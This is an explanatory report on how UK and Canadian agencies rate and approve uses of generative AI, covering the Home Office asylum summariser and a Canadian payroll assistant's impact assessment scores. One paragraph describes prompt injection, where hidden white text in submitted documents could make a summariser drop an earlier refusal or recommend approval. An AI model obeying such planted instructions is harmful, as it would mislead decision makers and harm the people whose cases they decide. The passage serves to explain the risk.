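# How public agencies decide which uses of generative AI are acceptable risks

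## What agencies publish about their generative AI and how risk is rated

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or code in response to a request. Government agencies use it to draft letters, search policy manuals, answer questions from staff and summarise long documents. Some of this work affects people's rights, and someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable before it starts. Several countries now require their agencies to record at least part of that judgement, and some require them to publish it.

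Since 27 April 2026, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has used a generative model to write short summaries of asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. The interview transcripts can run past 50 pages. The Home Office calls the tool Asylum Case Summarisation. Open Rights Group, in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), identified the model as GPT-4o, made by the American company OpenAI. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it took its facts from ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests.

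After trials in 2024, the Home Office itself decided that this use was acceptable. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the main reasons. Officials who had the summaries logged 23 minutes less per transcript than officials who did not, a saving of 32%. A sample of their decisions passed quality checks about as often as the other officials' decisions did. However, technical specialists read every summary before an official saw it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete.

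The Home Office has published only part of the record behind its tool for summarising asylum interviews. A week before the launch, Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, told Parliament that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish the tool's data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis that European data protection law requires before high-risk processing of personal data (Parallel Parliament (2026), *Asylum: Impact Assessments*). The department has since released the assessment only in redacted form. Tapp also said the department intended to publish its equality assessments after the launch. When the writer Sam Illingworth went through the public documents in late October, those assessments were still missing, and the government's public repository of algorithmic tools had no entry for the tool (Illingworth (2026), *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum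 Interviews*). The Home Office says that work on the tool began before entries became mandatory and that it is completing its records after the fact. It has refused to release the prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to put in a summary (Alsherif and Deen (2026), *AI in Asylum Decisions*).

### How a model fails on a case file

The summariser is a large language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots. It writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Nothing in that process checks the result against the facts, so a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a reader must go back to the transcript to see what is missing.

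Home Office specialists have checked 203 summaries since the launch and failed 45, or 22%, according to the freedom of information replies that Illingworth collected. Their marking form has five criteria, but a summary fails only if it is useless for getting oriented in the case or factually inconsistent. A low mark for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, does not count as a failure. In the trials, missing information was enough to reject a summary, so the 9% and the 22% do not measure quite the same thing.

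Personal data can leak in two ways. Staff may paste a citizen's details into a tool that sends them to an outside company, and a tool that searches an agency's own files may show employees records they are not authorized to see.

Quality may also vary between groups of people. A model may do worse on interviews conducted through an interpreter, or on countries that rarely appear in its training text. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but its trials were too small to test every characteristic, with 334 logged cases in the group that had the tool and 95 in the comparison group.

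Documents can also contain hidden instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the document as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. White text on a white page, invisible to the official, can therefore cause the model to leave out an earlier refusal or recommend approval. Attackers have less opportunity to do this through an interview transcript than through the letters and PDFs that members of the public send in.

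### The records and what they rate

Most procedures assess a use case, meaning one specific purpose for which an agency uses an AI system. The Home Office's second asylum tool, which searches country policy documents, runs on the same model as the first, GPT-4o, but the two tools are separate use cases with separate risks. General assistants, which are chat or office tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, are hard to assess this way because agencies give them to staff for many tasks and nobody can list their purposes in advance. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that 37 of 45 US agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a 2025 file that had no questions about data or oversight.

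An approval record is any published document in which an agency states the risks of a system and its grounds for using it. The records come in these forms:

- In a scored questionnaire, officials answer fixed questions and the answers add up to a rating. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat describes in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and it ends in an impact level from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact).
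- In a yes-or-no category test, officials decide whether a use meets a definition. US agencies have to determine whether the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people, in which case the use is high-impact AI.
- In a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), an agency describes what it will do with personal data, why it needs to, what could go wrong for the people concerned and what it will do to prevent that.
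- In an inventory or register entry, an agency lists a system's name, purpose, responsible office and stage of use, sometimes with a risk category.
- In a transparency record, an agency explains how and why it uses a tool. The UK's version follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which is mandatory for government departments and for their satellite bodies that serve or deal with the public, as the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* sets out.

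Agencies use questionnaires, category tests and DPIAs to judge a system's risk. A register entry mostly describes a system after someone has made that judgement, and it often omits the reasoning. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Nearly all the registers had fields for the system's name, the responsible organisation and the type of technology, but few had fields for risks, legal basis, outside evaluation or appeals. Canada's AI Register, which lists 409 systems, 86% of them for internal use, has the same gap. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found little in it about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems require of staff. The Government of Canada does link to the register, its guidance on generative AI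 and its material on impact assessments from one page, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*.

### Three ways of rating a risk

Agencies rate a use of generative AI by the decision it affects, the data it handles, or the likelihood and severity of potential harm. Many procedures combine these criteria, which matters because the same use can rate high on one and low on another.

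Rating by decision means asking what depends on the output. The American category test works this way, and so in large part does the Canadian questionnaire, although its score also covers the system's design, algorithm and data. Asylum decisions are among the most serious, but a summary of the asylum transcript only informs the decision, and an agency can argue that the official, who also has the transcript, does not base the decision on the summary. That argument does not work when risk is rated by data, because the transcript is full of details about religion, politics and violence that are just as sensitive whoever makes the final decision. A general assistant that drafts emails may rate low by decision, because it decides nothing about anyone, but it may have access to every mailbox and shared folder in a department.

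Project risk registers ordinarily rate each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for British government departments, applies this method to AI. A team scores each risk's impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). It scores likelihood as 1 for a probability under 5%, 2 for 5–20%, 3 for 20–50%, 4 for 50–80%, and 5 for anything above 80%. The team multiplies the two scores to get a risk score from 1 to 25, then compares it with the organisation's risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders are willing to accept.

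The example below uses the asylum summariser's error rates. The impact score of 4 is an assumption, and none of the results are Home Office ratings.

| Event | Probability | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One summary is flawed, at the rate in the trials | 9% | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One summary is flawed, at the rate in live checks | 22% | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| At least one of 20 summaries is flawed, at the rate in the trials | 85% | 5 | 4 | 20 |

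The last row assumes that errors are independent, so the chance that all 20 summaries are sound is 0.91 to the power of 20, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one flaw is about 85%. The tool is the same in the first and last rows, but the score rises from 8 to 20 because the event being rated is different. The toolkit's bands are probabilities with no period or number of uses attached, so each team has to choose one, and two careful teams could choose differently. Multiplication also gives a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) the same score as an almost certain but trivial harm (5 × 1), unless the team uses the weights that the toolkit permits.

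A risk rating also depends on whether the team has taken its safeguards into account. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is the risk that remains after them. For the asylum summariser, the main safeguard is human review, in which a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. Alex Norris, then a Home Office minister, told Parliament that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence*).

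How much this lowers the score depends on how many flawed summaries the officials catch. The live rate of 22% gives a score of 12. If officials catch nine in ten flawed summaries, about 2% get through and the residual score is 4. If they catch half, 11% get through and the score is 8. The catch rate could not be measured in the trials, because the specialists removed the flawed summaries before any decision maker saw them. In live use, the specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, according to Open Rights Group. People also tend to accept what a machine produces (automation bias), which is a reason to doubt that officials would catch nine in ten. Under the Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment*, a use with a high inherent rating goes to a board or senior executive regardless of its residual rating.

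### Published, approved and redacted

Agencies write these records about themselves. In the American inventory, for example, each agency rates the risk of its own uses, and the rating determines how many further questions it must answer. Agencies therefore have a reason to choose lower ratings to avoid extra questions, besides any wish to look careful.

Only 18% of countries require disclosure of government AI systems, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Where disclosure is required, the exceptions tend to cover the uses with the most serious consequences. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act sets up a public database of high-risk systems but puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section. In the UK, Open Rights Group's *New report* (October 2026) accuses officials of routinely citing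 national security to refuse requests about immigration systems, or to redact the answers so heavily that they reveal little.

Gaps in the repository also distort comparisons. The British courts service, prosecution service and schools inspectorate have all registered their summarising tools, but the asylum summariser is missing. Anyone who judged British summarisers from the repository alone would see only the ones that departments had registered.

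The American inventory is less affected by this because agencies must report whatever AI they use. For that reason, *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) treats it as close to a census, which is probably too generous. Das, Vashistha and colleagues cite a review by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories.

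Even a complete list of AI uses would omit those that agencies rejected. When Das and Guha sorted their records by stage, 49.5% of those with a known stage were operational, 6.5% were retired, and the rest were in planning, development or trial. They had no category for uses that an agency considered and turned down. This limits what anyone can infer from the approvals. Suppose every published record names human review as a safeguard. Agencies might reject proposals that lack it, or officials might write it on every form because there is a box for it. The published records would be the same in either case, so we would need to see the rejected proposals to distinguish between these explanations.

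## Canada: an assistant for pay cases, scored by questionnaire

Canada's published assessments show more of the reasoning behind an approval than most records do, because each one lists the answers and the points they earned. Anyone can change an answer, recalculate the score and see whether the rating changes. In 2024 Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department responsible for federal payroll, published two assessments of the same tool. The first covered a prototype that ran on invented data and the second covered a version that ran on real pay records, but both got the same score.

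The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an AIA for systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only advise the officer who makes the final decision, and it counts people who work for the government as clients. A tool that advises payroll staff on public servants' pay therefore needs an AIA, while tools that play no part in administrative decisions do not.

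### From answers to a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat explains the scoring on its current page about the questionnaire, dated May 2026. A department first answers the 65 questions about risk, which cover the project, the system, the algorithm, the type of decision, the decision's impact on people and the data. Each option carries a fixed number of points, and the total, at most 169, is the raw impact score.

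The department then answers the 41 questions about mitigation, which are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting other people and 67 for safeguards such as audit trails, bias tests and privacy measures. If it scores at least 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 points, it may deduct 15% from its raw impact score to get its current score. Otherwise the current score is the same as the raw score.

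The current score, as a percentage of the 169 possible points, determines the impact level. Level I ends at 25%, Level II (moderate impact) at 50% and Level III (high impact) at 75%, and any higher score means Level IV. On today's questionnaire, Level II therefore runs from about 44 points to about 84.

The raw score works as a measure of inherent risk and the current score as a measure of residual risk, but the deduction that links them is crude. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, and one with 62 gets the same deduction as one with all 77. The deduction doesn't depend on which safeguards earned the points or how well they work. Many of the mitigation questions begin with "Will you", so a department can earn the deduction with safeguards it has only planned.

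When officials do not know an answer, Treasury Board tells them to pick the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where an unknown safeguard gets no points, but on risk questions it gives a lower risk score to a team that knows less about its system. Treasury Board reduces this problem by requiring a second AIA before production, when the team should know more. But the published answers show only the chosen option, so a reader cannot tell whether a team that answered "No" was sure or did not know yet.

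Treasury Board recommends that departments answer the questionnaire with a team of people with varied expertise. It tells them to consult their lawyers and privacy officials, and expects them to have documents to support their answers. The online version in use before 2025 had around 80 questions and took at least 35 minutes, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site. For *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) interviewed two of the Treasury Board officials who run the process. They had set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. One of them, Benoit Deshaies, conceded that the published assessments varied in quality. He said they tended to be better when departments worked with his team, which departments were not required to do. Departments had published only 22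 assessments by then, almost half of them from the immigration department.

### The pay assistant's 54 points

Phoenix, the federal payroll system, has produced pay errors since its launch in 2016, and the department has a large backlog of cases to correct. The department's AI assistant is meant to save payroll staff from looking things up by hand. It compares the facts of a case with collective agreements, directives and job aids, then writes a summary with recommendations. For instance, it flags a recorded salary that does not match the rate in the relevant agreement. Staff then decide what to do. The first cases were all more than 365 days old and involved "actings", in which an employee temporarily fills a higher-paid job.

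Public Services and Procurement Canada published the first version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* in April 2024, when the assistant ran on synthetic data resembling records from Phoenix and the department's case system. The second version, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, followed in August 2024 and covered real data from Phoenix. Both versions have a raw impact score of 54, a current score of 46 and an impact level of II.

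Two other assessments show that the 46 is a raw score, not a percentage. A Government of Canada assessment of automated candidate evaluations has a current score of 28, and an employment insurance system in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* has a current score of 30. Both are Level I, but 28% or 30% would have put them in Level II.

To convert the pay assistant's points, one needs the maximums for the version of the questionnaire that the department used, 0.10.0. In spring 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed 51 risk questions with a maximum of 126 points and 34 mitigation questions with a maximum of 46. The points break down as follows, with today's maximums alongside:

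| Risk area | Maximum in 2024 | Pay assistant, both versions | Maximum in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 27 | 8 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 7 | 0 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 15 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 31 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 126 | 54 | 169 |

The raw score is 54 out of 126, or 43%. The 15% deduction required 80% of the 46 mitigation points, or 36.8. Version 1 had 37 and version 2 had 38, so both qualified. The deduction lowered the score to 45.9, which rounds to 46, or 36%. Both 43% and 36% fall in Level II, so the deduction did not change the level. Version 1 qualified by 0.2 points, and one more "No" among its mitigation answers would have left its current score at 54.

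Data accounts for 31 of the 54 points. The department got 12 points, four each, for taking data from several sources, for taking data from an internet- or telephone-connected device, and for connecting the tool to other IT systems. The five answers about how much the decision would affect people's rights, their equality and privacy, their well-being, their economic interests and the environment add up to 6 points.

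### Two versions, one changed point

Only one scored answer differs between the two versions. In version 1 the department answered "No" when asked whether it would use the information in a closed system, with no connection to the internet, an intranet or any other system. In version 2 it answered "Yes" and gained a mitigation point.

The "Yes" contradicts other answers in the same document. The department also said that the tool would connect to other IT systems and would need input from an internet- or telephone-connected device, and it described how database queries and software robots would extract account data from Phoenix. It may have meant that no data would leave the government's network, which would be a safeguard, but the question was about a stricter condition. The mistake did not affect the score, because 37 points were already enough for the deduction.

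The tool had meanwhile moved from synthetic records to real people's pay records, but its score did not change. The department had been cautious in version 1, scoring the data questions as if the prototype's synthetic records were real. It had declared that the tool took personal information as input (4 points), that this information was used in decisions about the people concerned (2 points), and that its security classification was Protected B or C, a marking for sensitive information (3 points).

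The department did not apply the same logic to its explanations of the impact answers. In version 1, it rated the impact on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy as "little to no impact" and explained that it was improving pay processing "using AI and synthetic data". That is a good reason, because synthetic data does not describe real people. In version 2, the rating is the same, but the explanation ends "using AI and production data". The department made the same substitution in its explanation for rights and freedoms. Production data does describe real people, so the explanations no longer support the ratings.

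There are other signs that the department edited the first version without reassessing the impacts. The section on economic interests in version 2 still describes the use of real data as something that may come later, although using real data was the reason for the new version. In both versions, the department reports that the tool cut the time staff spend on acting cases in the backlog by an average of 22%. But version 1 also states that the tool was running on synthetic data, and the department does not explain how it measured the time saved on backlog cases. Neither version gives an error rate for the tool's recommendations.

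The department did improve some answers. In version 2, it added that the usual checks on pay transactions would still apply to any the tool had influenced. It also listed the data more precisely, saying the tool would ignore details irrelevant to a case, such as the date of birth in an acting pay case, and would not use names because they do not affect a calculation.

### Answers that do not fit the question

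**Well-being.** The department rated the impact on people's health and well-being as moderate because, it said, the tool would spare payroll staff dull work, such as copying information from one screen to another, and so make them happier and less likely to leave. The department counted this benefit as a risk, which raised the score by one point compared with "little to no impact". It did not mention how an incorrect payment might affect the well-being of the employee who receives it.

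**Economic interests.** The rating is "little to no impact", although the tool exists to help decide how much people are paid. In explaining the rating, the department cites its own savings from greater efficiency and the possibility that more cases would be resolved. It does not mention that an employee could lose money if staff followed a wrong recommendation.

The department rated the effects of a decision as probably brief and reversible because staff can amend an incorrect transaction. But it had chosen the tool's first cases from those that had been open for more than a year. Correcting a new error could take just as long if it went into the same queue.

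**Recourse.** In both versions, the answer to whether clients who want to challenge a decision would have a recourse process is "No." The directive requires departments to tell clients about any recourse options that apply, whatever the impact level. Public servants may already have ways to dispute their pay, and the department may have meant only that it would not create a new one for the tool. But the answer as written means that there is no process.

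The department declared that the algorithm was neither a trade secret nor difficult to interpret or explain, and these answers scored zero out of a possible six points. It compared the algorithm to a recipe in which each step has to come in the right order. That comparison fits conventional software but fits a language model badly, because even a model's developers can explain only part of how it produces a particular sentence. The department's better argument is that the tool shows the steps behind each recommendation and cites the rule it applied, so staff can check the result. But the question was about the algorithmic process. The department did not name the model. If it bought one from a company, its answer about trade secrets is also doubtful, as is its statement that it had collected the training data itself.

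**Developers and users.** The Data Modernization team, which developed the tool, completed the questionnaire. The users are payroll staff, and the department listed its Pay Administration Branch separately among the groups to consult. But it answered "No" when asked whether a different part of the organization would use the system, perhaps because the team and the branch both belong to its Human Capital Management group.

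**Privacy checks.** In both versions, the department admitted that it had not verified whether its use of personal information was consistent with its existing privacy assessments and its public descriptions of the personal data it holds. The penalty was one point both in April, when the records were invented, and in August, when they were real. The department received a mitigation point for promising a privacy impact assessment.

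Some of the odd answers made the tool look riskier than it probably was. The department ticked image and object recognition as a capability, which added 4 points to its risk score for analysing images and videos, but it described a tool that works on payroll data and policy texts. It received another 4 points for internet-connected devices or sensors, though a payroll database is an unlikely example of one. It also lost the mitigation points for de-identifying personal information because it answered that it would not do so, although it was leaving names out, which arguably removes identifying details.

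The rating would stay at Level II after corrections in either direction. Without the points for images and connected devices, the raw score would be 46 and the current score 39, or 31%. If the department had instead taken all 6 points for the algorithm and rated the impact on rights, privacy and economic interests as moderate, the raw score would be 63, which is exactly 50% and the top of Level II, and the deduction would lower it to 43%.

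The published answers have another gap in the area on the type of decision, which had two questions in 2024. They include a description of the decision but no classification of it. If that area had also earned its full 7 points, the raw score would have been 70, or 56%, which is Level III. The deduction would then have lowered it to 47%, which is Level II. This is the harshest plausible reading, and few assessors would have given payroll the full 7 points. But under it, the level would have depended on the deduction, which the first version qualified for by a fifth of a point.

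### The department's case

The department based its case mainly on the people who use the tool. It answered that the tool would automate no decisions and that staff would review its output, make their own assessment and decide each case. They would see how the tool reached a recommendation and could correct it. They would also need a solid knowledge of pay rules to use the summaries, and the department presented this as a safeguard. Human review appears in the score mostly as the 2 risk points for partial automation and the 3 mitigation points for letting staff override the system and for logging when they do.

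Payroll also suits this kind of tool better than asylum does. Many answers, such as the date union dues start for someone who joins mid-month, are in written rules that a trained person can look up. A wrong payment is bad, but the department can usually correct it.

New cases were coming in faster than staff could close old ones, and the department had judged options without automation too slow. Leaving the backlog alone harms the employees who are waiting, but a questionnaire about the risks of automation gives that harm little weight.

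Finally, the department acted earlier than it had to. In 2024 the directive covered systems in production but not those in test environments, so a prototype using synthetic data probably did not need a published AIA yet. The department planned to involve lawyers, privacy officials and the unions. In a May 2024 statement, Public Services and Procurement Canada (2024) also described a trial in which payroll staff tested a tool called mPersona only on public documents, such as collective agreements, and then stopped using it.

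### What Level II demanded

The impact level determines which requirements of the directive apply. These were the main ones in 2024:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Gender-based analysis | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
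| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | Human makes the final decision | Human makes the final decision |
| Explanation | General, published | Individual, after a refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with verified completion |
| Continuity plan | None | None | Required | Required |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

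For peer review, a department had to consult either an expert from a government institution, a university, a relevant non-governmental organization or a specialist contractor, or an advisory board specified by Treasury Board. It then had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system went into production. It could instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the government's standard method for assessing how a measure affects people of different genders, ages, ethnic backgrounds and abilities.

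Two of the Level II entries matter most for the pay assistant. The system could operate without senior approval, although the official in charge of the program was responsible for the AIA, and decisions could be made without direct human involvement. The department argued that the risk was low mainly because of human review, but Level II did not require it to keep that review. If the department had later let the tool close simple cases by itself, it would have had to update its AIA to reflect the new scope, but a new Level II rating would have permitted the change. The promise to employees of a human decision is therefore a matter of departmental policy.

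Level III would have made the promise a requirement, and the deputy head, the department's top official, would have had to approve the system. The two levels meet at 50%, so a single point or the 15% deduction can determine whether a human must make the decision or only may be involved.

### The 2025 revision

The Treasury Board amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and greater consistency with other policies. It also says the questionnaire now has more questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more room for explanations.

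In 2024 the questionnaire gave no points for a system's capabilities and origins. It now gives up to 17, and the maximum for the algorithm has risen from 6 points to 15. The pay assistant had scored zero in both areas. A department can still declare its algorithm easy to explain, but the algorithm section now has nine questions instead of two, and that answer accounts for a smaller share of its points.

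The consultation draft of November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), gives a more exact idea of what officials wanted to fix. It differs in places from the directive now in force, but several of its proposals bear on the weak points in the pay assistant's record:

- The assistant deputy minister responsible for a program would have to approve Level I and Level II systems before they could operate.
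- At those levels a system could still make decisions by itself, but people would have to be involved in quality assurance and able to override it.
- Peer reviewers would examine the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system.
- Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected impacts and overrides, and act on what they found.
- Recourse would have to be timely, effective and easy to use.

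The draft also defined a system as being in production once it was in use and affected real clients, even during a beta test. The directive had no definition of "production" in 2024, so it was unclear when a pilot on real pay cases stopped being a test and the duty to publish a peer review began. Under the draft, this would happen as soon as staff acted on the tool's advice in an employee's case.

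According to Treasury Board's current page, departments must now approve their AIAs as well as complete them, and must approve them again after each update. A named executive who signs off on "little to no impact" for economic interests has a stronger reason to read the explanation given for that answer, but the scoring doesn't prevent the executive from accepting it.

### From reading cases to searching policy

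The department's descriptions of the tool kept changing after version 2. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Virtual Assistant* (2024) describes a pilot that answers staff in conversation, refers them to documents and performs calculations. By summer 2025, the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) credited the assistant with automating routine tasks so that staff could spend more time on the backlog and complex cases. It also included the assistant in the move from Phoenix to a new payroll system, Dayforce, because the department wants fewer open cases and cleaner data before it switches.

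On 27 March 2026 the department published an AIA for the Compensation Virtual Assistant, which was going into production. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) describes a search tool that takes questions from staff, checks approved policies and writes a structured summary with links to the original documents. The entry does not mention reading an employee's account or recommending how to close a case, the core functions of the 2024 tool, so it is unclear whether the department has dropped those functions or continues them in another tool.

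The main risk changes with the tool's purpose. The 2024 tool could misread a person's record and produce a wrong recommendation for that person. A search tool can misstate a clause in a collective agreement or miss a newer version of it, and staff who ask the same question might then repeat the mistake for many employees. The links make answers easy to check, but the department wants the tool to reduce searching through documents, and it saves the most time when staff don't open the links.

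The privacy risk should be lower if the tool reads only policy documents, but that depends on what staff type into it. For example, staff who ask what an employee is owed may include the employee's details.

The catalogue entry for the 2026 assessment gives no score or impact level and does not mention a peer review. The level matters because the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* makes peer review compulsory from Level II upwards. The tool scored 54 points in 2024. Removing the 10 for personal information and its security classification, and the 12 for connected devices, links to other systems and images, leaves 32 points out of 126, or 25%, which the deduction would reduce to 22%. Limiting the tool to search could therefore move it to Level I on the 2024 scale, where peer review is not compulsory. The present questionnaire has more questions about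 systems and algorithms, so its result could differ.

The public catalogue lists a gender-based analysis for the pilot, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GBA Plus Analysis Report*. The department also has an AI advisory committee, which the Open Government Portal describes as a source of advice on ethical considerations. Its members might qualify as peer reviewers, but general ethics advice is not a published review of a specific system, and neither of the 2024 assessments names a reviewer.

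## Canada: the AI systems that need no impact assessment

The pay assistant needed an AIA because payroll staff use it on individual employees' cases. If the department had used the same software only to draft briefing notes, it could have gone ahead without one. Each department judges for itself whether its system supports an administrative decision and so needs an AIA.

### Where the line runs

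In its guide on the directive's scope, the Government of Canada sets five conditions. A system needs an AIA only if it meets all of them:

- A department that the directive covers is using it. About 97 institutions count, but the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, does not, because its own statute exempts it.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
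- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement. Software that applies a published formula does neither.
- It is in production or on its way there. A pilot counts if its results feed into decisions about real clients.

For generative AI, most cases turn on whether there is an administrative decision. These are some of the government's own examples:

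| Task | In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising | A client's information, for officers deciding eligibility | An unclassified news article, for colleagues |
| Answering questions | A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Sorting applications | By complexity, on criteria the machine defined | By age or province, on rules set in law |

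The same model could write both summaries in the table. The Home Office can argue that its asylum summaries only inform the official who decides, but a Canadian department could not use that argument to avoid the questionnaire.

Drafting is harder to classify. The government lists research, brainstorming and drafting documents among the work outside the directive, on the ground that they do not affect anyone's rights. If an officer refuses a benefit and then asks a model to write the letter explaining why, the model is only drafting, because the officer has already decided. But the applicant will rely on those reasons to challenge the refusal, and an officer who had to write the letter and could not find good reasons might have reconsidered.

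Treasury Board advises departments to ask their lawyers when they are unsure whether a decision is administrative. It does not tell departments to publish a conclusion that a tool is exempt. Staff are supposed to document decisions to deploy generative tools. Anyone can request those documents under the Access to Information Act, but the requester must first suspect that the tool exists.

### What governs the exempt tools

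The main instrument is the Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, which covers both tools that need an impact assessment and tools that don't. The guide gives writing an email to invite colleagues to a team-building event and editing a draft that others will review as examples of low-risk uses, and summarizing client information and deploying a chatbot for the public as examples of higher-risk ones.

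Some systems in the higher-risk group do not need an AIA. A chatbot that only directs people to government websites is exempt, although it is a tool for the public. AgPal Chat, a federal chatbot for agriculture, seems close to this case because it draws on a website that covers more than 400 government programs and services. A farmer who gets a wrong answer about a grant may never apply for it, and then there is no administrative decision for the directive to cover.

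The guide on generative AI lists seven areas of risk: leaks of sensitive information, bias, inaccurate content, overreliance by staff, breaches of legal rights, confusion about whether a person or a machine is replying, and environmental damage. Its advice is that staff should not use generative AI at all "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Taken literally, this would rule out most summaries, which the guide lists among the things the tools can do. Employees therefore have to judge how strictly to apply it.

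Who approves a use under this guide depends on the information involved and where the tool runs. The department's chief security officer has to approve any use that involves protected or other sensitive information. Departments that run a tool on their own network should also seek approval from their chief information officer and their head of cyber security, and Treasury Board recommends a formal risk assessment at that point. Privacy officials advise on whether the tool needs a privacy impact assessment. For everyday drafting with harmless data, the employee checks the result and tells management that they used a generative tool.

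The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* (2025) is a separate instruction for one general assistant, a chat tool that came with Microsoft licences the government had already bought. It does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside the office programs. Dutch and Danish public bodies have assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot under data protection law.

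Each institution chooses whether to switch the chat tool on. Before it does, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires it to turn on Microsoft's enterprise data protection, limit sign-in to government accounts, and enable the Copilot sidebar in the Edge browser. The sidebar makes the tool easier to reach but does not make it safer. The notice refers staff to the guide on generative AI for information about the risks.

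Staff may use this version of Copilot only for unclassified information. Client files are normally marked Protected, so the rule should keep them out, but none of the three settings stops an employee from pasting one in. Treasury Board says it may audit which institutions have enabled the tool, but that audit would not show what staff put into it.

The federal government made more of the decision about translation centrally. Its *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate* directs institutions to use a government tool by default for AI translation of information up to Protected B.

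The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, from January 2026, gives the lead to departmental chief data officers and warns of harm to fairness, equity, privacy, security, legal compliance and the department's reputation. Before adopting AI, a department must consult its chief data officer and its privacy, security, legal, data ethics and equity teams about which assessments it needs. Riskier uses need more consultation. But the guide has no approval step, so it does not specify who can refuse a use.

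It also advises departments that lack the capacity to run an AI project to build their skills first and meanwhile experiment with free and low-cost tools, such as online generative AI. The departments least able to assess a system would therefore start with the tools they control least. Staff must not put personal information into publicly available tools of this kind.

The newest guidance, Treasury Board's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (May 2026), covers agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as producing text. Treasury Board asks for a named person accountable for each agent, tight limits on what the agent can reach, and a way to stop it and reverse its actions. It also warns that staff under pressure may gradually start treating an agent's summaries or rankings as decisions.

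That warning is a problem for the scope rule because departments usually decide whether a tool is in scope when they set it up. An existing system needs a new review after a significant modification, and the government's examples are new capabilities, a different group of clients or a different service. They do not include a change in how much staff rely on the tool. An assistant that began by drafting notes could come to shape decisions without anyone modifying it.

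The pressure on staff is likely to grow. The federal government plans to spend $1 billion on AI in departments and services while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029 (Pringle 2026, *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*).

### What the register adds

A system that needs no AIA can still appear in the federal AI Register, which opened on 28 November 2025 with entries from 42 institutions. However, the register excludes AI embedded in "low-risk commercial products", such as virtual assistants and spell checkers, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The announcement does not explain how to establish that a product is low-risk. By contrast, American agencies report common commercial tools in a collective list.

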